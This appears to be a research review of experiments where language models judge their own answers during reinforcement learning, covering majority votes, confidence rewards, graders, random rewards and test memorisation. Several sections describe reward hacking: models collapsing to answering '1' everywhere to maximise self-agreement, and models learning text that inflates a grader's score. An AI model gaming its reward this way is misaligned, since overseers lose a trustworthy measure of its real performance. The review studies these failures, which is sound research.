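Checking a sudoku solution is easier than finding one, but it is less obvious that checking is easier for a question such as who won a particular election, because a model that can't answer the question may also be unable to identify the correct answer. Song and colleagues tested this with 3,610 factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly. Grading its own answers added less than one percentage point, and the smaller models did no better.

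Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) find in *The Future of Facts* that models do have a gap between confirming facts and producing them, but that the gap depends on how often a model has been trained on the fact. They taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to eight open models. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. With more training, the gap usually closed. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the ability to produce a fact faded faster than the ability to confirm it.

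Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If those rates applied to its own answers, filtering 1,000 of them would keep 400 right and 60 wrong, raising accuracy to 87%. That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, and a model may find its own mistakes more convincing than someone else's. This may also be why Song and colleagues, who had models grade their own answers, found almost no gap. Davidson and colleagues did not train any model on answers filtered in this way.

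They also found that after they replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but confirmed both versions as true. A model like this, used as a checker, would let outdated answers back into the training data.

### What the models leave out

The linear models assume one set of true coefficients and measure success by the distance to it. Language has no such target, because many different answers can be equally good. Distance to the truth also doesn't measure loss of variety, which Song and colleagues observed. As their models trained on self-graded answers, the gap fell to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, declined for large k. They attribute this to the models failing to recognise rare correct answers and settling on wrong ones.

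The largest omission is a verifier that changes during training. The convergence results hold θ_c or the right answers fixed, and the sharpening theory takes all its scores from the original model, but developers often retrain a grader or replace it with a newer version of the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* leaves such cases to future work. Its equations suggest that in the extreme case, where the verifier's centre moved to the model's current estimate after every round, the accepted points would lie evenly around that estimate. The filter would then no longer shift the estimate in any direction, and random errors would build up from round to round, as they do without a filter. If people kept correcting the verifier against new real data, both the verifier and the model could instead move towards the truth.

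## Experiments that replace the external checker with the model's own judgment

In theory a model can gain from judging its own answers, but theory doesn't say how much of a real run's improvement would survive without the checker. Researchers can measure this by training two copies of a model on the same problems with the same algorithm. One copy earns rewards by matching an answer key. The other earns them by agreeing with its own majority, by being confident, or by passing a model that grades answers. A simple way to compare the two is the share of the gain that remains without the key:

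share = (score with model judgment − starting score) / (score with true key − starting score)

If the key raises a model from 40% to 60% and a vote raises it from 40% to 55%, the share is 75%.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran this comparison on mathematics problems (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025). At each training step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 16 problems and was rewarded by majority vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang trained one model twice in the same way, with identical problems at every step (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026). Chen, Fu and colleagues compared several substitutes for the answer key on three models (*JURY-RL*, 2026), including a separate grader model and self-certainty, a confidence reward that is higher when the model concentrates its probability on few possible next tokens.

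*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The model judged each of its solutions several times, and the researchers paired solutions it clearly accepted with ones it clearly rejected. They then trained the model, without reinforcement learning, to make the accepted solutions more probable relative to the rejected ones. In the comparison run, they accepted or rejected the model's solutions by checking them against the true ones.

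| Study | Model and training problems | When measured | Test | Start | True key | Model judgment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | Final step | MATH-500 | 43 | 78 | Vote 78.5 | about 100% |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, DAPO (harder) | Final step | MATH-500 | 52 | 86.5 | Vote 71 | 55% |
| Wilson and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, DeepScaleR | Step 20 | MATH-500, most common of 64 answers | 74.7 | 84.5 | Vote 77.2 | 26% |
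| Chen and colleagues, JURY-RL | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, MATH | Best checkpoint if the run collapsed | Nine benchmarks | 24.0 | 35.6 | Vote 32.6, confidence 29.8, grader 34.0 | 75%, 50%, 86% |
| Chen and colleagues, JURY-RL | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | Same | Nine benchmarks | 28.0 | 31.5 | Vote 30.9, confidence 28.4, grader 30.9 | 83%, 11%, 82% |
| Chen and colleagues, JURY-RL | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | Same | Nine benchmarks | 29.5 | 43.9 | Vote 41.4, confidence 41.0, grader 41.6 | 83%, 80%, 84% |
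| Qi and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, puzzles | One round | Puzzles | 7.8 | 12.5 | Self-grading 8.4 | 13% |
| Qi and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, puzzles | One round | Puzzles | 31.0 | 46.6 | Self-grading 40.7 | 62% |
| Qi and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, puzzles | One round | Puzzles | 47.5 | 53.6 | Self-grading 51.1 | 59% |

The scores are percentages. The first two rows are approximate because Wilson and colleagues read them off a graph. In the puzzle rows, self-grading was tried with four settings for how clear a verdict had to be, and the table shows the best result, which favors self-grading.

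Model judgment kept more than half of the gain in most of these comparisons. The smallest Gemma model is an exception, as the earlier theory would predict, because a model that solves 8% of the puzzles is also a poor judge of solutions. The share is low in the row from Wilson and colleagues because their test scores only the most common of 64 answers. On single attempts, training on the majority vote raised accuracy by 23.7 points and training on the true key raised it by 26.2, a share of 90%. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give on its first try an answer that it could already reach by voting. Training on the true key did this too, but it also changed many more of the model's most common answers.

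Results for confidence rewards vary much more between papers than results for votes do. Wilson and colleagues also collected results from Zhao and colleagues' paper proposing the self-certainty reward, in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept 90% of the gain on two mathematics benchmarks after training on MATH. In JURY-RL, the same model kept about 21% on those benchmarks with the same training set and reward. Such a large difference between two attempts at the same comparison is a reason to distrust any single percentage for this method.

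### How a wrong majority can give mostly right rewards

A majority vote can mislabel most problems and still give most attempts the right reward. The best-known example, cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), comes from *TTRL*, in which Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained models on majority votes. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

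Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a hard problem whose answer is 7. Three attempts give 12, one gives 7, and the other 28 give different wrong answers, each appearing at most twice. The vote picks 12, so it wrongly rewards three attempts and denies a reward to the correct one. The other 28 rightly get nothing, so 87.5% of the reward decisions are correct. If all of the 63% of problems with a wrong majority looked like this, 37% + 63% × 87.5%, or about 92%, of all reward decisions would be correct.

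The 92% figure makes the rewards look more useful than they are, though. Under the earlier advantage formula, each of the three attempts that answered 12 gets about +3.1, and the only correct attempt gets −0.3. A checker that rejected every attempt would have been right on 31 of the 32 for this problem, but the model would have learned nothing from it. The 92% therefore shows that wrong majorities do limited damage per attempt, but not why training on them improves the model.

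### Why the errors cancel across a batch

Wilson and colleagues explain the improvement by the combined effect of all the problems in a batch. Each problem contributes a gradient, the direction in which its rewards would push the model's parameters, and training adds these gradients into one update. Because all problems share the same parameters, the update changes the model's behaviour on every problem. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient caused less than 0.4% of the change in the Qwen3 models' output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the problem it belongs to. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems that could be compared, and the combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of those 76.

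The analysis splits the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_key + E

G_key is the update that the true key would have given on the same attempts. β measures how much of G_key is missing from the vote's update, and E is the part of the vote's update that points in an unrelated direction. A positive β has the same effect as a smaller step, so only E can move training in the wrong direction.

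The size of E depends on whether the errors on different problems point the same way. Suppose each problem contributes one unit in a common, useful direction and an error of six units in a direction of its own. With four problems, the useful parts add up to 4 and the errors to about 12, because unrelated errors grow only with the square root of their number. With 256 problems, the useful parts add up to 256 and the errors to about 96. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the useful part, and a larger batch doesn't help. In that case the ratio of E to G_key approaches

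ε · (s_e / s_g) · √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

Here ε is the fraction of problems where the majority answer is wrong, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of an error and of a gradient computed with the true answer key. ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the gradients align between problems, on average. A value of 0 means unrelated, and 1 means identical in direction.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, gradients computed with the true answer key had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority vote was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. When the vote was wrong, gradients computed from its answers had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. The cosine similarity between the answer-key update and the majority-vote update, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.93 on the first batch and 0.97 by step 20.

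In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues varied the pattern of the errors but kept their number the same. Flipping about 20% of the true key's verdicts at random did not change the expected direction of the update. They then flipped the same number by a rule, rejecting the longest correct answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones, and the update's cosine with the true update fell to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from correctness. Confidence rewards resemble these rule-based errors because they favour one style of answer on every problem. After a correction for answer length, their cosine with the true update was 0.94 or higher on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models, which may partly explain the poor Llama result in the table.

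This account also explains how training on votes can correct a wrong majority, which voting on a single problem cannot do. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times the rate expected from resampling alone. Only 3 of the other 68 changed from right to wrong. The result is compatible with the data-processing inequality because the model's answers to other problems already contained the methods needed for those 13.

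The evidence for cancellation is strongest within a single step. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 26 steps, and the run with the true key ended ahead even though each update was so similar. Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't close the gap. The vote's errors at different steps were also slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03 compared with 0.40 for the true-key gradients, so they built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

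### What happens when the run continues

In longer runs, the errors stop cancelling out. When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, majority-vote training at first kept pace with training on the true answer key. Its accuracy on three held-out competitions peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy of the run with the true key, and then fell sharply. The run with the true key kept improving. On the easier MATH problems, majority-vote training collapsed similarly after more than two passes through the data. The collapsed model wrote what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

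Such a model earns the highest possible reward because it always agrees with itself. This is worse than the build-up of random errors that the linear model predicts when a verifier follows the model, because a majority-vote reward pushes the model towards agreement, which it can easily reach by ignoring the question.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with every self-generated reward they tested. The choice of method affected only when the collapse came, and even the most stable settings collapsed by roughly step 1,000. Gupta and Joshi cite one of He et al.'s majority-vote runs, in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, slightly worse than a coin toss, while the measured reward kept rising.

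The arithmetic behind the 92% figure helps to explain this fall. Rewards were mostly right at first because the model's wrong answers were scattered, but majority-vote training makes its answers converge. If all 32 attempts at the earlier problem come to give 12, all 32 rewards are wrong. As the answers converge, the accuracy of the rewards falls towards the share of problems where the majority answer is right.

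Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, saw accuracy fall from 44.0% to 2.4% when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes. By the last 50 steps, the model answered "1" to almost every problem. That answer is correct for about 2.4% of the problems, which explains the remaining accuracy. Meanwhile, the average reward, which includes a point for correct formatting, rose from 1.354 to 1.996.

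Ye and colleagues trace the collapse to parameters that the model uses for every problem. If "1" gets slightly more votes than other answers in a batch, training makes it a little more probable on every problem, and it gets more votes in the next batch. A larger batch can't remove this error because it has the same direction across problems. Once every attempt gives the same answer, all rewards equal their mean, so the model gets no training signal to change that answer.

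A model can lose abilities before its average accuracy visibly falls. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Lin and colleagues in which three models trained on majority votes lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for 0.7%, while their accuracy on single attempts stayed level or rose. The models had become more consistent on the problems they could still solve.

### Harder problems and fresh problems

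Problem difficulty affects how soon this happens. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of the MATH-500 problems but on 73% of those from the 2024 AIME competition. Shafayat and colleagues tested the effect by training a model on only the easiest third of DAPO. The model didn't collapse in three passes through this subset, and it performed about as well as a model trained on the whole set with the correct answers. This also worked when they picked the easy problems by how strongly the model's own answers agreed, which requires no answer key.

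A constant supply of new problems also makes collapse more likely. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it soon gave one fixed answer to each, so training had nothing left to change and accuracy stayed up. A study by He and colleagues also found that small training sets prevented collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. With thousands of problems, each new batch rewards the model for agreeing with itself on unfamiliar questions, which it can do very reliably by giving the same stock answer to all of them. Results from training on a small test set therefore poorly predict results from training on a large training set, and vice versa.

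### Whether collapse can be prevented without an outside signal

Two remedies change the training method but keep the model as the only judge. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem once and used the winning answers as a fixed answer key. Training became stable and reached a level similar to ordinary majority voting. The stored answers contained just as many mistakes, but the model could no longer increase its reward by changing its votes. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, votes from the original model were almost as accurate as current ones but delivered only 63% of the true-key component of the update, compared with 98% for current votes. The two results are compatible because a smaller step in a good direction slows training but doesn't make it collapse.

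Ye and colleagues kept taking votes from the current model but stopped training from directly adjusting the tokens of the final answer. The reward could then affect only the reasoning and formatting, so the model couldn't learn to write "1" regardless of the problem. They also made the reward proportional to an answer's share of the vote, and added votes that the model cast after comparing pairs of solutions. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the three models scored within 0.7 points of what they achieved when trained with the true answer key, and training stayed stable through ten passes over the data. Training without outside information therefore doesn't always cause collapse, at least in runs of this length. The method still can't correct an error that the model makes consistently.

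Ye and colleagues also tried using separate graders, three models that other researchers had trained to score reasoning. The accuracy of the model being graded fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2% within 30 to 40 steps, sooner than with majority votes. A grader's verdict on an answer such as "12" can change with the text before it, so the model can learn to write text that raises its score. Checking against a fixed list of answers prevents this because the preceding text doesn't affect the verdict.

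### What a little outside checking restores

The least demanding use of an external signal is to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Scores on the other tests were then close to their best. Stopping there keeps the early gain but doesn't add the later improvement that training with true answers makes possible.

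In JURY-RL, Chen and colleagues check the majority answer with a proof. The model votes, an automated system translates the problem and the winning answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a theorem prover then tries to prove that the answer is right. If δ is 1 when the proof succeeds and 0 when it doesn't, attempt i receives

r_i = δ · [attempt i gave the majority answer] + (1 − δ) · fallback_i

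where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 otherwise. The fallback penalises attempts that gave the unproved majority answer and favours the more common of the remaining answers. On the nine benchmarks the three models scored 35.4, 31.9 and 43.9, compared with 35.6, 31.5 and 43.9 for the true key.

The proof check accounts for only part of this recovery. Averaged over the three models, plain majority voting scored 35.0. Adding the proof check, with no reward when the proof failed, raised the score to 35.8, and adding the fallback raised it to 37.1, about the same as the true key's 37.0. More than half of the improvement over voting came with the fallback, although the fallback also relies on the prover to identify doubtful majorities. The outside signal was also imperfect, mainly because models did the translating. Of the answers the Lean system accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% of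 those the grader model accepted.

Another of their variants exposes a problem with the comparison. Its fallback rewards the majority answer even when the proof fails, so by the formula every attempt gets the same reward as in plain majority voting. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2 with this variant and 41.4 with plain voting. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score to rewarding unproved majorities, but plain voting does that too. The difference more likely comes from when they measured each run. Ye and colleagues, whose baseline scores match those in JURY-RL, say they used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint of each collapsing run. Plain voting would then have been scored before it collapsed, and a method meant to work without labels would have had some help from labelled data.

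Gupta and Joshi report that Wang and colleagues, in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), obtained true answers for 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when they targeted particular problems but not when they picked problems at random. The survey also describes a checker that used software tools and was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Using its verdicts to give some votes more weight improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made training worse.

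Results on the logic puzzles show that the timing of the outside check can also matter. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five, and changed the judge in each round.

| Judge in the first round | Judge in the second round | Accuracy on puzzles with 2 to 8 people |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model | 44.8% |
| True solutions | The model | 48.0% |
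| The model | True solutions | 53.3% |
| True solutions | True solutions | 53.3% |

Replacing the true solutions with self-grading did not reduce accuracy in the first round, but reduced it by about five points in the second. The second-round drop may have occurred because a later round with a true checker can undo earlier mistakes, or because that round used harder puzzles, which the model grades less well. A further experiment supports the first explanation. It used the easy puzzles in both rounds, and a true checker in the second round still raised accuracy to 53.2%, compared with 43.3% for self-grading. On puzzles with six to eight people, the scores were 30.2% and 20.3%.

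The external checker made less difference for a larger model. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% when it criticised and revised its own solutions, compared with 53.6% for one round with true solutions, so self-critique achieved 87% of the gain from true solutions. However, the two runs differed in more than the judge. The run with true solutions used them only to sort first attempts, while the self-critique run could also learn from revised attempts.

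### How far the design isolates the checker

In these experiments, how much a true answer key adds to a model's own judgment depends on the model, the problems, and the length of training. On fairly easy problems and early in training, the key adds little to accuracy on single attempts. On harder problems, and in long runs on large problem sets, it can account for the whole difference between a model that keeps improving and one that answers "1" to everything. On DAPO, majority-vote training peaked at about twice the starting accuracy, which was 75% of the final accuracy reached with the true key. That peak represents about 60% of the gain the key had produced by the end of training, and the share fell as training went on.

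Step counts are also hard to compare across papers because the number of attempts per step varies. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues used about 82,000 attempts in 20 steps, while the one by Shafayat and colleagues used about 256,000 in 500 steps.

The gain that both copies share can't depend on the key, but it need not come from the model's judgment either. Both copies practise the answer format and work on problems that people selected for their short, definite answers. Some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random, and 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math's original training data also probably included some of the usual test problems. The comparison covers a narrow range of tasks, too. He and colleagues point out that voting works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same. That is easy for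 numbers, but two correct programs or essays rarely match word for word, so a majority vote can't replace the checker on those tasks without another way of grouping the answers.

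## Experiments that keep the checker and change the model

The experiments with votes and graders hold the model fixed and change the checker. The reverse experiments give several models the same checker, problems and training method. If the checker supplied the improvement, the models should gain about equally. This prediction is only rough, because a model that starts at 9% has more room to improve than one that starts at 49%, and a model whose answers never pass the checker has nothing to learn from.

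In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo families. Each model trained for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR mathematics set, making 16 attempts per problem, and the researchers tested it on MATH-500. When the reward came from the true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points from 49.4%, and OLMo2-7B gained 15.5 from 9.0%. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8%, and no reward raised it by more than 7.4 points. Gains from the same checker therefore differed about fourfold between models, although the survey by Chen and colleagues links stronger self-improvement to stronger checkers.

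The training signal also depends on the model. Wilson and colleagues split their problems into two halves and computed the update that the true answers would give on each half. The two updates pointed in more similar directions for Qwen models, with cosines of 0.61 to 0.84, than for Llama models, with cosines of 0.37 to 0.44. The number of problems varied, and using more problems makes the updates agree better, but this doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.80 with 151 problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 0.44 with 208.

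### Rewarding wrong answers and coin tosses

Shao and colleagues then replaced the reward for true answers with four weaker rewards. The majority reward went to the answer that the untrained model had given most often in 64 attempts. The format reward went to any answer written inside the box that the prompt asked for. For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only problems where the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded attempts that gave that answer. For the random reward, a coin toss decided whether each attempt was rewarded.

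Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 27.1 points when rewarded for majority answers, 24.1 when rewarded for wrong answers, 21.4 when rewarded at random and 13.8 when rewarded for formatting. None of these four rewards raised OLMo2-7B's score by more than 0.4 points, and the worst lowered it by 8.3. Rewarding wrong answers also improved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, while the Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse without an informative reward.

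These results weaken the evidence for voting in the last section. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority answers kept 93% of the gain from true answers, but coin-toss rewards kept 74%, so most of that 93% need not come from correct votes. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include runs like the coin-toss one as controls.

### What the model did differently

Much of the effect comes from a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before the experiment. It wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with any of the weaker rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

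Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps. Their percentages give the following changes in the number of right answers.

| Style before and after | True answers: problems | Change in right answers | Coin tosses: problems | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | 165 | +14 | 268 | −9 |
| Code, then prose | 160 | +32 | 57 | +7 |
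| Prose, then code | 72 | +36 | 142 | +64 |
| Prose, then prose | 103 | +62 | 33 | +16 |
| All | 500 | +144 | 500 | +78 |

When rewards were decided by coin tosses, 64 of the 78 additional correct answers came from problems where the model switched to code. When rewards were based on true answers, switching to code accounted for only a quarter of the improvement, and the largest part came from problems that the model answered in prose both before and after training. The two rewards therefore changed the model in different ways, which can't be seen from the total scores. Some of the improvement on problems answered in prose is probably due to better formatting, since the test program could read only 78.9% of the untrained model's answers.

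Forcing models to use Python had a similar effect without any training. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15.0 points, while Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 8.2%. But code explains only part of the gains from training. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding format no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so rewarding them still favours mostly sound reasoning.

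The starting score also depends partly on the arbitrary choice of prompt. Replacing the standard instructions with a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as large an improvement as 300 steps of training with coin-toss rewards gave.

### Why coin tosses push a model anywhere

Shao and colleagues trace the push from random rewards to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far training can move a token's probability before the model makes new attempts. Without clipping, random rewards should push the model in no particular direction, because under the advantage formula every answer is as likely to gain as to lose. In their runs, the limits were 0.8 and 1.2 times the token's old probability. A token at 85% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 102%, but a token at 2% reaches it at 2.4%. Clipping therefore restricts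 increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing code, which happens to help it reach correct answers.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the average gain from random rewards disappeared, although some individual runs still improved a lot. They left the exact mechanism open in the original paper. In their February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to clipping and add that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

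*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the same model and found nearly the opposite. Runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the part due to clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages to zero, while a small effect in a constant direction can build up.

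They propose that random rewards suit models that are already strong on the training problems. Suppose n of G attempts are correct. True rewards would give the correct attempts a combined advantage, before scaling, of

n(G − n) / G

and random rewards lose exactly this much on average. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so a stronger model loses less. But the loss equals the entire advantage in both cases, which leaves correct answers with no average advantage at all. The formula can explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why they improve.

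Chance may account for part of the disagreement. Chen, Li and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues found random rewards don't consistently improve reasoning and can make it worse. The random-reward runs by Mao and colleagues, described earlier, also varied widely. Random changes to a model will sometimes produce a useful behavior, and a researcher who sees only a few runs can mistake this for a reliable effect.

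### Test problems that the model had already seen

A simpler explanation for the Qwen results is that the models had memorised parts of the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

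Shao and colleagues' own results on newer problems support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, rewards based on true answers raised the score by 15.3 points, and rewards based on coin tosses raised it by 10.2. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than all the models, true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little.

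For a test that no model could have memorised, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with five or ten steps. Because the answers had many decimal places, they gave partial credit for coming close:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the right one (they add a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero). True rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable training with at most marginal gains, and rewarding only inaccuracy quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation, rather than mathematical strength, explains the earlier gains from random rewards.

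The arithmetic test doesn't fully isolate memorisation, because it also differs from MATH-500 in subject, difficulty and reward. For example, a habit of writing imaginary code could help with a word problem but not with long division. Memorisation is also compatible with clipping, since Wu and colleagues argue that clipping favours likely tokens and that memorised answers consist of them.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside the trained model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers, it got better at predicting the correct MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of problems and solutions. Llama and OLMo got worse at predicting both. The researchers also copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and traced the recall of answers to around layers 18 to 20. Strengthening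 or weakening particular neurons there raised or lowered scores on the leaked problems.

Their selection of problems weakens this evidence. They treated every problem that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which would include any that the model newly solved by writing code rather than by recalling the answer. Their results on LiveMathBench are more informative, because the small gains there were on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. This suggests better formatting or better use of existing skills.

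Chen, Li and colleagues reject memorisation as the main cause because random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before an unclipped run became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't gain in the same way, though its training data may have included the test, so memorisation isn't enough on its own. It may still be necessary, since the researchers note that the Llama model's base and its teacher both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

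Wu et al. and Yan et al. found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3 models. Some comparisons in the last section tested Qwen3 models on MATH-500, so part of the gain they showed with both true answers and votes may come from recall.

### Whether training adds abilities or only makes them reliable

If random rewards can draw out abilities that a model already has, true rewards might do little more. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by RLVR did better than their base models, the versions before this training, when each had one attempt, but the base models did better when each had many.

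A trained model can score higher than its base model with one attempt per problem and lower with many. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 80% however many attempts it gets. The base model scores 1 − 0.99^k with k attempts, which is 1% for k = 1, 15% for k = 16 and 92% for k = 256. Training has made the model reliable on most problems, but it can no longer solve the others, which the base model occasionally could.

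Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used, and concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers could add new ways of reasoning. The loss of rare solutions fits earlier evidence that a model's output can narrow even when every round is checked against an answer key.

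High values of k can overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 blind guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Wu and colleagues found one such lucky answer, from Llama3.1-8B, which solved a 2025 AIME problem with faulty reasoning. Even a genuine solution that appears once in 256 attempts is little use to someone who can't recognise it. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the checker turned such rare successes into dependable ones, which is a large practical gain even if every solution came from the base model.

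The random arithmetic problems provide some evidence against a strict limit. After training with true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the trained model had learned to apply its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with the same rewards on the same problems, didn't pass its own best of 16. But 16 attempts are too few to settle the dispute, since in the example above the base model is far behind at 16 attempts but ahead at 256.

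On harder problems, a model that never succeeds gets no signal from the checker. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues for training with a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order of difficulty. Simple arithmetic shows why the order could matter. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will almost never include a success. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to one in 100, about 15% of groups will include one, and the checker can reinforce it. Repeating this over several levels of difficulty could make a model reliable at problems that its base version would almost never solve. The people who chose and ordered the problems would then deserve part of the credit, along with the model and the checker.

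The length of training may also matter. Shao and colleagues suggest that RLVR teaches no new abilities, but they limit this suggestion to the amounts of computing that open-source projects use. Each of their runs included about 300,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Dividing a gain between the model and the reward

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo2-7B can be used to try to separate the verifier's contribution to the improvement from the model's. The table gives gains on MATH-500 in percentage points. OLMo2-7B's result with random rewards falls within the range of its results with the four weaker rewards.

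| | Random reward | True reward | Added by the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | −8.3 to +0.4 | +15.5 | 15.1 to 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +21.4 | +29.1 | 7.7 |
| Added by the Qwen model | 21.0 to 29.7 | 13.6 | |

Take the upper end of the range, +0.4. Going from OLMo with random rewards to Qwen with true rewards raises the gain by 28.7 points. Changing only the reward raises it by 15.1, and changing only the model raises it by 21.0. These add up to 36.1, which is 7.4 more than the whole. Statisticians call the discrepancy an interaction:

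29.1 − 21.4 − 15.5 + 0.4 = −7.4

Either change alone would supply these 7.4 points, so they can't be credited to only one of the two. They make up 26% of the 28.7 points. At the lower end of the range, the overlap is 16.1 of 37.4 points, or 43%.

The credit for the overlap depends on which change comes first. If the reward changes first, it accounts for 15.1 points and the model for the remaining 13.6. If the model changes first, it accounts for 21.0 points and the reward for 7.7. The reward's share is therefore 53% or 27%, based on the same four numbers. The Shapley value, a common convention, averages over both orders and assigns 11.4 points to the reward and 17.3 to the model. It is a rule for sharing credit fairly, and no measurement could show that its division is the true one.

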